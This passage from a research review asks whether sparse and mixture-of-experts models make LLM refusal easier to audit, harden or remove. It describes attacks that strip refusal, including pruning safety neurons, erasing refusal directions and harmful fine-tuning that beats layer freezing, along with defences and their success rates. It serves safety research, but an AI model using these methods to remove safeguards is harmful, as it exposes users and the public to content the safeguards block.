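After subtracting the unsteered answers, steering the experts in the same layer recovered about 56% of the whole-layer effect without a system prompt and about 36% with a long safety prompt. Marbut and colleagues suggest that attention handles refusals prompted by instructions in the text, while the experts store refusals learned in training. This is plausible, but they did not test attention separately.

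### Where new safety training goes

Safety training can also work by changing which experts process each token. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, trained all of OLMoE's weights to resist three kinds of jailbreak, which raised its rate of harmless responses from 10–47% to at least 99%. When they forced the trained model to process each prompt using the original model's routes, the rate fell to 54–61%, a loss of more than half of the improvement. Part of this loss may have occurred because training had adapted the experts and routers to each other, but the new refusals did depend on which experts the tokens reached.

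Liang and colleagues then confined the training to selected experts, about 10–15% of those in each layer, and adjusted the routers separately. Returning those experts to their original weights cut harmless responses from 100% to 31%, while doing the same to an equal number of random experts cut them only to 92%. Much of that difference was to be expected, because most of the random experts had never been retrained. Copying the retrained experts into the original model was more informative, raising harmless responses from 10% to 74%. This shows that a minority of experts can hold much of a safety behaviour if developers train it into them, but not that ordinary training would concentrate it in the same way.

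### A stricter test

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, used a design that would suit a study of refusal. They studied Command A+, which has 218 billion weights, 25 billion of them active for each token. From routing data, they picked six groups of 16 experts that seemed to specialise in a language or a skill, and fixed their predictions before disabling anything. A group counted as a module only if disabling it damaged its own speciality more than disabling 16 random experts did, and at least three times as much as it damaged any other speciality tested.

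Only the Arabic group passed Salomone and colleagues' stricter statistical rule. The mathematics and coding groups mattered to their own subjects but were too entangled with other abilities to pass. The researchers suggest that Arabic is easier to separate because its script and vocabulary are distinctive, whereas skills such as mathematics and coding draw on shared computation. Refusal might fall between the two, because its stock phrases may be easier to separate than the judgement of harm behind them.

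They did not test a safety group. To do so, they would need to choose the experts using one set of harmful prompts, disable them on another set, and compare the results with those from disabling random groups of the same size. Testing harmless prompts on the same subjects would show whether the experts are involved in refusal or respond to the topic.

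## Does sparsity make a safety mechanism easier to audit?

An auditor of a chat model wants to know which harmful requests the model will answer. A list of test requests covers only what its writers thought of, so it would help to read the refusal mechanism and work out where it fails. The circuit behind refusal would have to be small enough to read and faithful to the model, meaning that it produces the same behaviour through the same computation. A second search should also find much the same circuit, because otherwise the auditor can't tell which description to trust. Above all, the circuit should predict how the model behaves on inputs that weren't used to find it.

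Gao and colleagues found a 16-fold reduction in edges in sparse models, but this measures only circuit size. A method that searches for the smallest possible circuit can sacrifice the circuit's other qualities.

### Predicting mistakes from a circuit

Gao and colleagues came closest to a real audit with a circuit that counts brackets. Their model had to finish a Python list with one closing bracket if the list was flat and two if it was nested. The circuit works in three steps. Each opening bracket activates a few detector channels in the residual stream. An attention head in layer 2 then spreads its attention almost evenly over all the tokens so far, so its output is an average:

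depth signal ∝ (opening brackets so far) / (tokens so far)

Finally, a head in layer 4 compares this signal with a threshold and makes two closing brackets more likely if the signal is higher.

Anyone who reads these steps can spot a weakness. The signal is an average, so it depends on the length of the text as well as on the nesting. Suppose, with invented figures, that the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens gives 0.2, and a flat list with one in 10 tokens gives 0.1, so the model gets both right. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens with the same two brackets, the signal falls to 0.05 and the model closes one bracket instead of two. If a comment with two stray opening brackets comes before a flat list, three brackets in 15 tokens give 0.2 and the model closes two brackets instead of one.

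Gao and colleagues predicted both mistakes from the circuit and then produced them. Long nested lists caused mistakes in the full model, not just the extracted circuit, and in dense models of similar ability. The comment trick is particularly convincing, since few testers would think of it without seeing the circuit. The dense models' mistakes are weaker evidence that those models use the same circuit, because long lists could cause other mechanisms to fail too.

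The circuit took some work to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues also left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 connections, and compensated by rescaling two of the remaining signals. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

An equivalent result for refusal might be a circuit that computes its harm signal by averaging over the whole prompt. A reader could then predict that a long, harmless introduction would weaken the signal, and test this on the model.

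### Describing weights one at a time

Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each circuit they interpreted, which is too slow for a whole model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim automated part of the work in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They asked when a single weight matters, without first choosing a behaviour to explain.

They set the weight to zero and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote 100 short Python functions that might pick out those places. To test a function, they removed the weight everywhere and restored it only where the function applied. The share of the damage that this undoes is

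recovery = 1 − (L_f − L) / (L₀ − L)

where L is the model's normal loss, L₀ is its loss without the weight, and L_f is its loss with the weight restored only at the chosen places. A description passes if its recovery is at least 75% and if restoring the weight everywhere else undoes at most 25% of the damage. It may apply to no more than half of all tokens, which excludes descriptions such as "any word".

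The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights whose description passes. The strict test uses ten more samples of text and counts a weight only if its average score is reliably high.

| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
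| Dense, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The range of 12–31% for sparse models in the paper's abstract doesn't match any one column. The ranking of the four models is more dependable than the percentages, because it stayed the same when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used other language models to write the descriptions, while the rates changed by up to 30 percentage points.

The two story models make the fairest comparison, since they share an architecture and training data. But the dense one has about 50 times as many nonzero weights, and few of them have much effect individually. A description of a weight is hard to verify when removing the weight barely changes anything. The gap therefore partly reflects how widely dense models spread their computations, but that spread also makes them harder to audit.

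Descriptions of weights can add detail to descriptions of neurons. One neuron in the sparse Python model is active on numbers, and its nine input weights have separate roles, such as responding to one-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers. But even in the sparse models, at least 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strict test. An auditor can learn from a description that passes when a weight matters, but not what the weight contributes in those cases.

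The method is also poorly suited to refusal, because the Python functions can use only nearby tokens. One weight in the quotation-mark circuit had no valid description based on the current token alone, but a function that could also check the previous eight tokens scored 0.83, above the pass mark of 0.75. A weight that matters when a request is harmful would probably have no accurate description of this kind, since harmfulness depends on meaning. Worse, a function that looked for words such as "poison" might reach the pass mark on ordinary text but mislead the auditor about requests that avoid those words.

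A model's parts may be readable without weight sparsity. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) kept the weights dense but allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block to be active at a time. A language model described 100 of these neurons and then used its descriptions to predict when each would be active. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same prediction loss and 50% for guessing. The circuits behind 15 of the sparsely activated model's predictions were small, with a median of 12 neurons.

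Each of those circuits explains one prediction on one prompt, whereas each of Gao and colleagues' circuits covers a whole task. But Gao and colleagues also limited how many activations could be nonzero, so sparse weights may not be the only reason their models are readable.

### A small circuit can be the wrong circuit

An independent replication of Gao and colleagues' work largely confirmed that sparse training leads to smaller circuits, but also found that these circuits can misrepresent the model they come from. Its author trained models on simple stories and extracted circuits for small language tasks, using trained switches as Gao and colleagues had done.

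One task was to continue a sentence such as "when Rita went home" with "she" or "he". In a nonsense version, the right continuation was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task needed only about 10 nodes, so the nonsense circuit was at least harder to find. But since the search can build a mechanism the model never uses, it could also produce a tidy refusal circuit that plays no part in how the model refuses.

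Some components behaved differently in the extracted circuit than in the full model. In one circuit, a node was negative on female names and close to zero elsewhere, but in the full model the same node was also positive on male names. In another, an attention head that attended specifically to the earlier name in the full model attended equally to every token, because extraction had removed the parts that direct its attention. The circuit still worked because its only remaining channels responded to names and almost nothing else. An auditor could therefore describe either circuit perfectly and still be wrong about how the full model works.

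The most serious problem for an audit is that an extracted circuit can fail on new cases. The model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with the right pronoun, in this case "him". The prompts used to extract the circuit always contained one male and one female name, so matching the first name's gender and choosing the opposite of the second's worked equally well. Only matching the first name works when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in such cases (considering only "him" and "her"), so it must mostly match the first name.

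In 77 of 100 runs from different random starting points, the search found a circuit that performed well enough on the original prompts. Many of those circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when the names had the same gender, so they had captured the wrong rule. A search for a refusal circuit could fail in the same way. If every harmful request in its examples mentioned a weapon, a circuit that detects weapon words would pass, even if the model recognises harm more broadly.

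LayerNorm explains part of this, because it amplifies the few signals that remain when a search disables most nodes. Holding LayerNorm's scale at the full model's value made the circuits much larger. It also helped the larger model's circuits handle names of the same gender, but it made the smaller model's circuits worse at this, so it isn't a complete remedy.

The replication's author blames the extraction method and doesn't conclude that sparse training has failed. A better search might find faithful circuits in the same models, though they might be larger. The replication set disabled nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. Zeroing usually gave smaller circuits, but the author later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, even the "she" or "he" task took about 100 nodes. Because the methods differ, some of the criticism may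 not apply to Gao and colleagues' own circuits.

Gao and colleagues accept that mean ablation is an imperfect test. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with its value on some other text instead of its average. It also swaps activations that should be equivalent under the explanation, to check that this makes no difference. Their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, and in early experiments they found the replacement requirement alone much harder to meet than mean ablation.

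Another option is to disable many different subsets of the discarded nodes, instead of always disabling all of them. A search that always disables everything outside the circuit can produce a set of deletions whose errors happen to cancel. This would be much less likely if the subsets varied, especially if an adversary chose them.

### Would a second search find the same circuit?

The 77 successful runs in the replication show that searches of one model can find circuits with quite different behaviour. Sheng and Fu instead compared the circuits' parts, in models trained on short logical proofs. They searched the same models twice, grouped the connections in each circuit by layer and type, and measured the overlap between the ten most important groups. It was 0.78–0.80, where 1 would mean identical sets.

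The overlap of 0.80 is only slightly above chance. In the model with 75% of its weights at zero, random sets of the same size overlapped by 0.75–0.77. The two searches' rankings of the groups agreed more clearly than chance, so the results were not arbitrary. But an auditor who saw only the 0.80 would greatly overestimate how well established the circuit is.

The size of a circuit was easier to reproduce than its contents. Sheng and Fu compared models that had undergone three different kinds of training before reinforcement learning. Repeated searches ranked the three in the same order by circuit size, even when the searches represented attention differently. A claim that one model has smaller circuits than another can therefore be sound even if nobody can say exactly which parts belong to them. Such a claim is enough to study the effect of sparsity, but an auditor needs to know which parts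 make up the circuit.

Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers state which kind of circuit they report, how they extracted it, how they broke ties and how much overlap to expect by chance. Tie-breaking matters because it accounted for most of the apparent similarity between the attention heads in their dense and sparse models.

None of this work tests whether repeated searches of a sparse model find the same refusal circuit. In the dense pretrained models that Yu, Huang and colleagues studied, repeated searches found refusal circuits that overlapped by only 26% on average. Sparse training might increase the overlap by removing some of the interchangeable parts, but the proof models give no clear evidence that it does.

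### Using old tools on a pruned model

If Zhang's image classifiers are a guide, pruning probably doesn't leave an auditor with fewer nodes to read. Auditors may still have to examine pruned models because companies deploy them. This would take much less work if tools built for the dense original still functioned on the pruned version.

Auditors can use a sparse autoencoder, which turns a model's activations into features, most of them inactive, and then rebuilds the activations from those features. An auditor can look for a feature that is active on harmful requests, switch it off and see whether the model stops refusing. Pruning changes the activations, so a feature may not mean the same thing afterwards.

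In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó tested existing autoencoders on pruned versions of two of Google's Gemma models. They measured the share of the variation in activations that the autoencoders failed to reconstruct.

| | Dense | Wanda, 50% | Magnitude, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.1% | 2.4% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26.7% | 37.3% | 53.3% |

The paper concludes that the autoencoders remain usable on models pruned with Wanda, up to 50% sparsity. The Gemma 3 result suggests this is too optimistic. Pruning half the model's weights with Wanda raised its perplexity from 64 to 34,020, so it could no longer predict text usefully. The autoencoder still reconstructed the broken model's activations accurately, so a small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the features serve the same function as before pruning.

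Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, tested those jobs directly. They pruned half the weights of four language models and kept the original autoencoders. In one test, they switched off the features for an unwanted association, such as one between gender and profession, and checked whether the association disappeared. In another, they checked whether switching off the features for one concept left other concepts unaffected. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B, averaged over its layers. Higher scores are better throughout.

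| | Dense | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions preserved by the rebuilt activations | 0.987 | 0.968 | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| Removing an unwanted association | 0.284 | 0.182 | 0.250 | 0.230 |
| Affecting only the chosen concept | 0.0450 | 0.0131 | 0.0330 | 0.0325 |

An auditor who checked only the reconstruction score would miss most of the damage from pruning. After pruning with Wanda, that score was the same as in the dense model, but interventions on a single concept were 27% less selective. After magnitude pruning, the score fell by only 2%, while selectivity fell by 71%.

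Gupte and colleagues explain the difference between pruning methods by how much each one changes the activations. If pruning changes a weight matrix by ΔW, the average squared change in its output is

ε² = average of ‖ΔW x‖²

where x is the matrix's input. Suppose one weight is 0.1 and its input is typically 10, while another weight is 0.5 and its input is typically 0.2. Deleting the first changes the output by 1, and deleting the second changes it by only 0.1. Magnitude pruning deletes the smaller weight anyway. Wanda takes the size of the input into account and deletes the larger one. SparseGPT also considers how the inputs vary together, so the theory predicts that it should do the least damage. In practice, Wanda did as well or better on both tests of intervention. The theory sets only an upper limit on the reconstruction error, so it needn't predict every result.

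The damage was worst in the middle layers on average, and evidence from dense chat models suggests that refusal depends heavily on layers in that region. The formula averages over ordinary web text, where harmful requests are rare, so pruning could keep that average small and still greatly change the activations on harmful requests. This would fit Chhabra and Khalili's finding that calibrating Wanda on refusals preserves more safety. Gupte and colleagues did not test chat models, so nobody yet knows how well a feature for harmful requests survives.

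Training a new autoencoder on the pruned model would avoid the mismatch, but the features it finds could depend heavily on its random starting point. Borobia and colleagues trained several autoencoders on the same model from different starting points, and fewer than 4% of the features in one had a close match in another. Two auditors could therefore get almost entirely different lists of features from the same model.

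The same result casts doubt on the finding that rarely active features survive pruning best. Borobia and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on the dense and pruned versions of Gemma 3 and matched 67% of the features after 30% pruning with Wanda. It would be odd for pruning to change the features less than a new random start does, so both autoencoders probably began from the same random start. Rarely active features get few training updates and may have matched only because neither copy had moved far from that start.

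Even without pruning, a sparse autoencoder's features match a model's real units imperfectly. Korznikov and colleagues could check this because their model's neurons are already readable. On average, the autoencoder feature that best matched a neuron had a cosine similarity of only 0.47 to what that neuron writes to the residual stream. A transcoder, which learns to predict an MLP block's outputs from its inputs, reached 0.71.

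### The cost of a readable model

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as comparable dense models, both to train and to run. Graphics processors get their speed from multiplying large, solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a matrix break up those blocks. Sparse models are therefore not faster to run, even though most of their multiplications are by zero. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply blocks can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the more flexible units.

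Training also takes extra computation because a weight set to zero can become nonzero again, so the program has to calculate an adjustment for every weight, not only the few that are nonzero. Gao and colleagues think training could be made much more efficient, but they argue that even specially designed chips could not make scattered weights as efficient as dense ones. In their summary of the work, they consider it unlikely that anyone will ever train the most capable models this way.

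Other methods of making a model's parts readable need far fewer resources. Korznikov and colleagues' model needed about eight times as many MLP neurons as a dense model with the same loss. Yan and colleagues' method, which rewrites an existing matrix as the product of two sparse ones, needs even fewer resources. According to *Sparse Weight Decomposition Checkpoints*, the page for their published models, they fitted one GPT-2 matrix with only 16,384 tokens of text. The model's loss rose by less than 0.001 when half the entries in the two new matrices were zero, and by about 0.008 when three-quarters were. However, using fewer resources doesn't make a circuit faithful, and researchers have not yet used either method on refusal.

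### Building a bridge to a dense model

Gao and colleagues propose using a sparse model to explain a dense one that already exists. They train the sparse model together with a set of translators, called bridges, one before every attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder, which turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which does the reverse. Besides the usual error in predicting text, training reduces three others:

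- the difference between the translated activations and the real ones, in both directions;
- the change in the dense model's predictions when its activations cross a bridge partway through and the sparse model finishes the calculation;
- the same change when the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes.

The mixed runs tie the two calculations together. Without them, the sparse model could produce similar activations through a different calculation. Training on every mixture would take too much compute, because a model with L blocks has 2^L of them, so Gao and colleagues used only runs that switch models once.

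Researchers tried this on a dense model with four layers. A channel in the bridged sparse model records whether a string began with a single or a double quotation mark. The researchers gave both models a string that began with a double mark, set the channel to its value for a single mark, and sent the change across the bridge to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end with a colon worked less well.

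The experiments show that a readable part of the sparse model can control the dense model's behaviour, but not that the dense model produces that behaviour through the same steps. This gap is especially important for refusal because Arditi and colleagues could already control refusal in dense chat models without a bridge, using a direction calculated from average activations. A bridge would be worth building only if it revealed how the model identifies a request as harmful.

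Gao and colleagues suggest saving computation by training a bridged model on a narrow but important range of tasks, such as refusal, deception or goal-seeking. They think the result could support a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a bridge for refusal. Small-scale bridges do exist, such as the public model *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625*, which links a two-layer sparse model to a small dense one and was trained on simple stories.

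Refusal may be a broader task than its nearly yes-or-no output suggests, because the requests can be about chemistry, fraud, medicine or anything else. A sparse model that matched a chat model's activations on all of them would need much of the chat model's knowledge. Developers could require a match only along the refusal direction, which would be easier but would leave out much of the reasoning that leads to it. They would also have to include many kinds of jailbreak in training, because a bridge that matched the chat model only on plain requests might fail on the prompts an auditor most needs to understand.

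The bracket experiment suggests a way to judge a bridge for refusal. An auditor could use the sparse circuit to write requests that the dense chat model should wrongly answer, then try them on that model. A second tester, with the same time but no access to the circuit, could do the same. If the auditor's requests succeeded clearly more often, the circuit would have revealed something about the model that ordinary testing had missed.

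## Does concentration make refusal easier to remove?

If weight sparsity makes the neurons behind refusal easier to find, it may also make refusal easier to remove, because an attacker could delete the same neurons that an auditor identifies. This assumes that the attacker has the weights, that those neurons are necessary for refusal, and that the model has no backup for them.

Anyone can get the weights of an open model, but users of a closed model can usually only send it requests. The other two assumptions depend on the model. A circuit can be sufficient for refusal without being necessary for it, and Siu and colleagues found signs of backup routes in dense chat models. An attacker also wants a model that can still write a useful answer, so it matters how much the circuit's parts contribute to other tasks.

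Nobody seems to have tested the argument on a weight-sparse model. The best evidence comes from dense models retrained so that refusal depends on more neurons.

### Rebuilding refusal in other neurons

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko first found the neurons that respond most differently to harmful requests and closely matched harmless ones. They froze these neurons and switched off the fifth whose responses differed most. While training the rest of the model to prefer safe answers, they switched off another fifth every 200 steps, until the model had to refuse without any of them. They then switched all the neurons back on, so the finished model had both its old refusal mechanism and whatever had developed to replace it.

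For each request, the training data contain a safe answer and a harmful one. The preference method DPO minimises

loss = −log σ(β [log(p(safe) / p₀(safe)) − log(p(harmful) / p₀(harmful))])

Here p is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, p₀ is the probability that the original model assigns to it, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls if the safe answer becomes more likely or the harmful one less likely.

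The table shows how well attacks worked before and after this training. The first three columns of results give average StrongREJECT scores on 313 harmful requests, so lower is safer. The last column gives the share of harmful requests that the model answered after ten kinds of rewording, such as slang, role play or an appeal to authority.

| Model | Pruning, same search method | Pruning, different search method | Erasing the refusal direction | Reworded requests |
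|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 42% → 13% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48% → 18% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53% → 33% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 69% → 27% |

The first pruning attack finds neurons by the same method that selected them for training, so the other attacks are a fairer test. Against Llama-3-8B protected by an older defence called Circuit Breaker, the first pruning attack scored 0.16 and the second scored 0.79.

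General ability hardly changed. Scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning shifted by −3.7 to +3.0 points. The models refused 1–4% of harmless requests that sound harmful, compared with 2–5% before, although the training data included other requests from the same collection.

Scores on a test of truthfulness rose by 9 to 14 points, but spreading refusal over more neurons probably had little to do with it. *No Single Neuron of Failure* reports results for both a similar defence and ordinary safety training. In Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary training raised the score on one version of the same test from 46.5% to 51.8%, and the spreading defence raised it to 52.0%.

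### Does the spreading provide the protection?

Extra safety training could make a model harder to attack even if refusal stayed in the same place. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko checked this on Gemma. Preference training alone lowered the score under the first pruning attack from 0.71 to 0.52. Switching off random neurons during training lowered it to 0.50, and switching off the safety neurons lowered it to 0.23. About 40% of the improvement therefore came from the extra training, and most of the rest depended on which neurons were switched off.

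This is good evidence that the method reduces dependence on the original neurons, but Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not measure how widely refusal was spread afterwards. Some of the protection might come from a weaker ability to write harmful text, since the DPO loss rewards making harmful answers less likely. They also did not report how well the hardened models worked after the attacks pruned them. This matters most for their toughest test, which used 15 rounds of pruning instead of five and raised the scores only to 0.25–0.39. By then the attack had removed 15% of the neurons, which may have left the models unable to write a useful answer to any request.

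*No Single Neuron of Failure* addresses both gaps. After an attack that deleted 3,700 neurons, its hardened Qwen2.5-7B still answered every harmless request in the test and did slightly better at school mathematics than before the attack. To measure concentration, the researchers repeatedly deleted the neurons that mattered most to refusal until refusal had weakened by a fixed amount. This took 183 neurons in the original model and 8,004 in the hardened one, or roughly 0.03% and 1.5% of each model's MLP neurons. The second figure may partly reflect the training, which kept 8,000 neurons switched off. Even so, refusal clearly depended less on a few neurons in the hardened model.

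Here too, much of the added resistance came from extra safety training. The 3,700-neuron attack succeeded on 279 of 313 harmful requests against the original model and 9 against the hardened model. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, with no neurons switched off, reduced the successes to 38 or fewer.

A defence that spreads refusal over more neurons can still leave it dependent on a single direction. After hardening, erasing the refusal direction in Qwen2.5-7B still worked on 289 of 313 requests, compared with 299 before. But the same defence cut successes from 133 to 17 in Llama-3.2-3B, and Dashtbani and Dmitrienko saw large drops in three of their four models.

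### What redundancy costs an auditor

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, built backups at the level of directions. In each of ten rounds, they found a direction that controlled refusal, erased it along with all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse without them. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions found so far, the erasure changes an activation h to

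h′ = h − QQᵀh

After this training, erasing all ten directions from Llama-3-8B raised the success rate of harmful requests only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison model, Coalson and Hong erased only the latest direction in each round. That model also acquired several directions that could each trigger refusals, but erasing all ten raised the success rate to 97%. Mechanisms that are each sufficient to trigger refusals can therefore share a weakness unless training forces them to work independently.

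The extra mechanisms are hard to interpret. The last five directions in the hardened Llama model were almost inactive on harmful requests, yet the model kept refusing after all ten were erased. Coalson and Hong think the later rounds probably produced mechanisms that no search for directions can capture. An auditor could study all ten directions and still not know why the model refuses.

Redundancy also makes failures harder to predict. If refusal depends on one mechanism, any request that mechanism misses will get through. With three independent mechanisms, a request gets through only if all three miss it, so an auditor has to understand all three and how they combine. Auditing the model before spreading its refusal mechanism would not solve this, because the finished model would contain backups that nobody had examined.

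If a developer builds several small, readable circuits to keep both advantages, an attacker with the same map could delete three almost as easily as one. Removing refusal also damages abilities the attacker wants to keep when both depend on the same parts. Coalson and Hong found some evidence of this. In three of four original models, deleting safety neurons raised attack success to at least 85% while general accuracy fell by less than 8%. In the hardened models, accuracy had fallen by about 19% by the time attacks first became that successful.

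Weight sparsity is supposed to help auditors by reducing such overlap, so that each part has fewer functions, but this could also make refusal easier to remove. A neuron that only triggers refusals is easy to describe, but an attacker can delete it without losing any of the model's other abilities. If it also helps the model understand chemistry, it is harder to describe, and deleting it would weaken that ability too. The trade-off between readability and protection may therefore depend as much on how many functions each part serves as on how many parts there are.

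### Protecting the layers where refusal seems to be

A developer who knows where refusal is located in a model might try to protect that part instead of spreading refusal out. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this defence on six models from four families against harmful fine-tuning, in which someone retrains a chat model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers.

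To locate the damage from such training, they ran the original and retrained models side by side and copied the original's activations into the retrained one, a layer at a time. Copying in an early layer did little, because the altered layers after it still ran. Refusals returned quite abruptly from a certain depth onwards, which in Llama-3.1-8B was layer 15 or 17 of 32, depending on the set of training runs.

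This suggests freezing every layer up to that depth as a defence. Lee and colleagues did so and repeated the training with 100 harmful examples. The original models had refused 91–100% of harmful requests. The retrained models refused 0–3% with those layers frozen, and 0–7% with the same number of layers frozen at the other end of the network instead. In Llama, the depth at which refusals returned moved up to layer 27 or 28. The training had broken refusal in another way, by changing only the unfrozen layers.

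Freezing the located layers did lead to fewer unsafe answers than unrestricted training, according to the safety classifier Llama Guard. In the larger OLMo model, 23–63% of answers were unsafe, compared with 89–96% when other layers were frozen. Many answers were neither refusals nor unsafe, and two-thirds of those contained a legal or ethical warning. In Llama, however, at least 89% of answers were still unsafe.

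The defence worked better against small amounts of harmful data. With the located layers frozen, Llama kept refusing after training on ten harmful examples but not after 25. When 5% of a mixed training set was harmful, Llama still refused 74–92% of harmful requests, but at 15% the rate fell to 8–14%. Freezing can therefore protect a customer whose data contain a few harmful examples by accident, but an attacker can overcome it by using more.

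Lee and colleagues also tried a repair that relies on the damage being concentrated. They removed the two largest components of the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix. After short training runs on four models, this restored refusal rates to 76–100%. It worked less well after longer training, and an attacker who knew about the repair could defeat it completely by spreading the change over more components.

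A classifier trained on the original model's activations still usually ranked harmful requests above harmless ones when applied to the retrained models. It separated the two groups almost as well in models with no safety training, so the distinction seems to come mostly from pretraining. Harmful fine-tuning mainly breaks the connection between recognising harm and refusing. Because an attacker can break that connection at any of several stages, freezing one stage leaves the others exposed.

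Redundancy makes it harder to remove refusal by deleting a few neurons, but further training can change all the backups together. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko excluded harmful fine-tuning from their study.

### Using a located circuit to adjust refusal

Developers can also use a map of refusal to change which requests a model declines. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) scored the output channels of the MLP blocks by how much each affects the difference between refusing and complying. They kept the top 15% or 20%, which contain less than 5% of the model's weights.

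They then trained two copies of the model on the same harmful requests, one to refuse and the other to comply, and changed only the weights in the selected channels. The edited model is

θ′ = θ₀ + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

where θ₀ stands for the original weights, θ⁺ for the refusing copy, θ⁻ for the complying copy, and α for the strength of the edit. Subtracting one copy from the other cancels much of what both learned from the requests themselves, leaving mainly the difference between refusing and complying. The result runs like any other model, with no extra step when it answers a request.

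Kasliwal and colleagues tested six models on crime, hate, health advice, legal advice and sexual content, which gives 30 combinations of model and topic. The original models refused 1–65% of the requests they were supposed to decline, and the edited ones refused 14–93%. Refusals of harmless requests ranged from 0.6% to 15.8%. In the two models with the most detailed results, scores on a broad knowledge test stayed within 1.5 points of the original, but one edit lowered the score on an instruction-following test by 8.5 points.

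Restricting the edit to the circuit helped less on average than it did for crime requests, the best example. In that category, Llama-3.1-8B refused 83.6% of harmful requests and 2.6% of harmless ones after the circuit edit, compared with 86.0% and 15.4% after an edit to all the MLP output channels. Averaged over the five categories, it refused 65% of harmful requests after either edit, and restricting the edit reduced mistaken refusals only from 8.3% to 5.6%. Gemma-3-4B refused slightly more harmful requests after the circuit edit (69% compared with 66%) and made about as many mistaken refusals.

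A sharper test of whether the circuit matters is to edit the lowest-scoring channels instead of the highest-scoring ones. In Llama, editing the highest-scoring channels gave a refusal rate on harmful requests about 20 points higher on average than editing the lowest-scoring ones. In Gemma, the advantage was less than 4 points, and editing the lowest-scoring channels worked better on health advice. Editing many different parts of Gemma can apparently change refusal, much as harmful fine-tuning could remove it through different layers.

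Kasliwal and colleagues describe their edit as auditable because anyone can check which weights changed. A developer reviewing an update can use this check to confirm that over 95% of the weights are identical to those of a version that passed its tests. The check doesn't show how the changed weights produce refusals or whether the edit affects only the intended category. The circuits for different categories shared far more channels than expected by chance, and editing for one category usually increased refusals in others. Kasliwal and colleagues did not test whether someone with the edited weights could remove the added refusals.

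### How much risk does concentration add?

Refusal is already easy to remove from dense open-weight models, so concentrating it further could do little additional harm. In Coalson and Hong's tests, erasing one direction raised the success rate of harmful requests against Llama-3-8B from 2.5% to 92%. Neither that attack nor harmful fine-tuning requires a readable circuit. A smaller refusal circuit in a sparse model might still let an attacker remove refusal with less damage to other abilities, or remove only some kinds of refusal.

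The stronger objection to concentration is that it might rule out a useful defence. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) points out that fine-tuning is the developer's last chance to strengthen a model before publishing its weights. Spreading refusal out at that stage can make deletion attacks much less effective, and a developer who keeps it concentrated for auditing gives up that protection. An attacker willing to retrain the model may still remove refusal that has been spread out, but one who relies on a ready-made pruning tool might not be able to.

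The argument fails for a closed model because it assumes access to the weights, which outsiders don't have. The developer can still use a map of the refusal circuit. Concentration would become dangerous if someone stole the weights or an insider misused their access. Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models, which gives outsiders a limited way to change the weights, but the company can inspect the training data, restrict which layers change and test the result before anyone uses it.

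Prompts can still exploit a concentrated mechanism in a closed model. Coalson and Hong found that six kinds of jailbreak all weakened the refusal direction's activation, by up to 83%. Training with backups lowered the average success rate of these attacks from 28% to 1.6% across five models. These were open models, but the attacks work through the prompt, and some need no access to the weights. Redundancy may therefore be worth some loss of readability even if nobody outside the company can edit the model. However, a closed model's developer depends less on the model's own refusals, because it can also screen requests and answers with separate filters that users cannot delete.

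## Does sparsity make it easier to remove dangerous knowledge or abilities?

If weight sparsity makes refusal easier to delete, it might also make dangerous knowledge easier to delete. Researchers call this unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data. Much of the early work responded to privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their data. The claim that sparsity helps comes from experiments on image classifiers in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023).

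### Measuring what a model has forgotten

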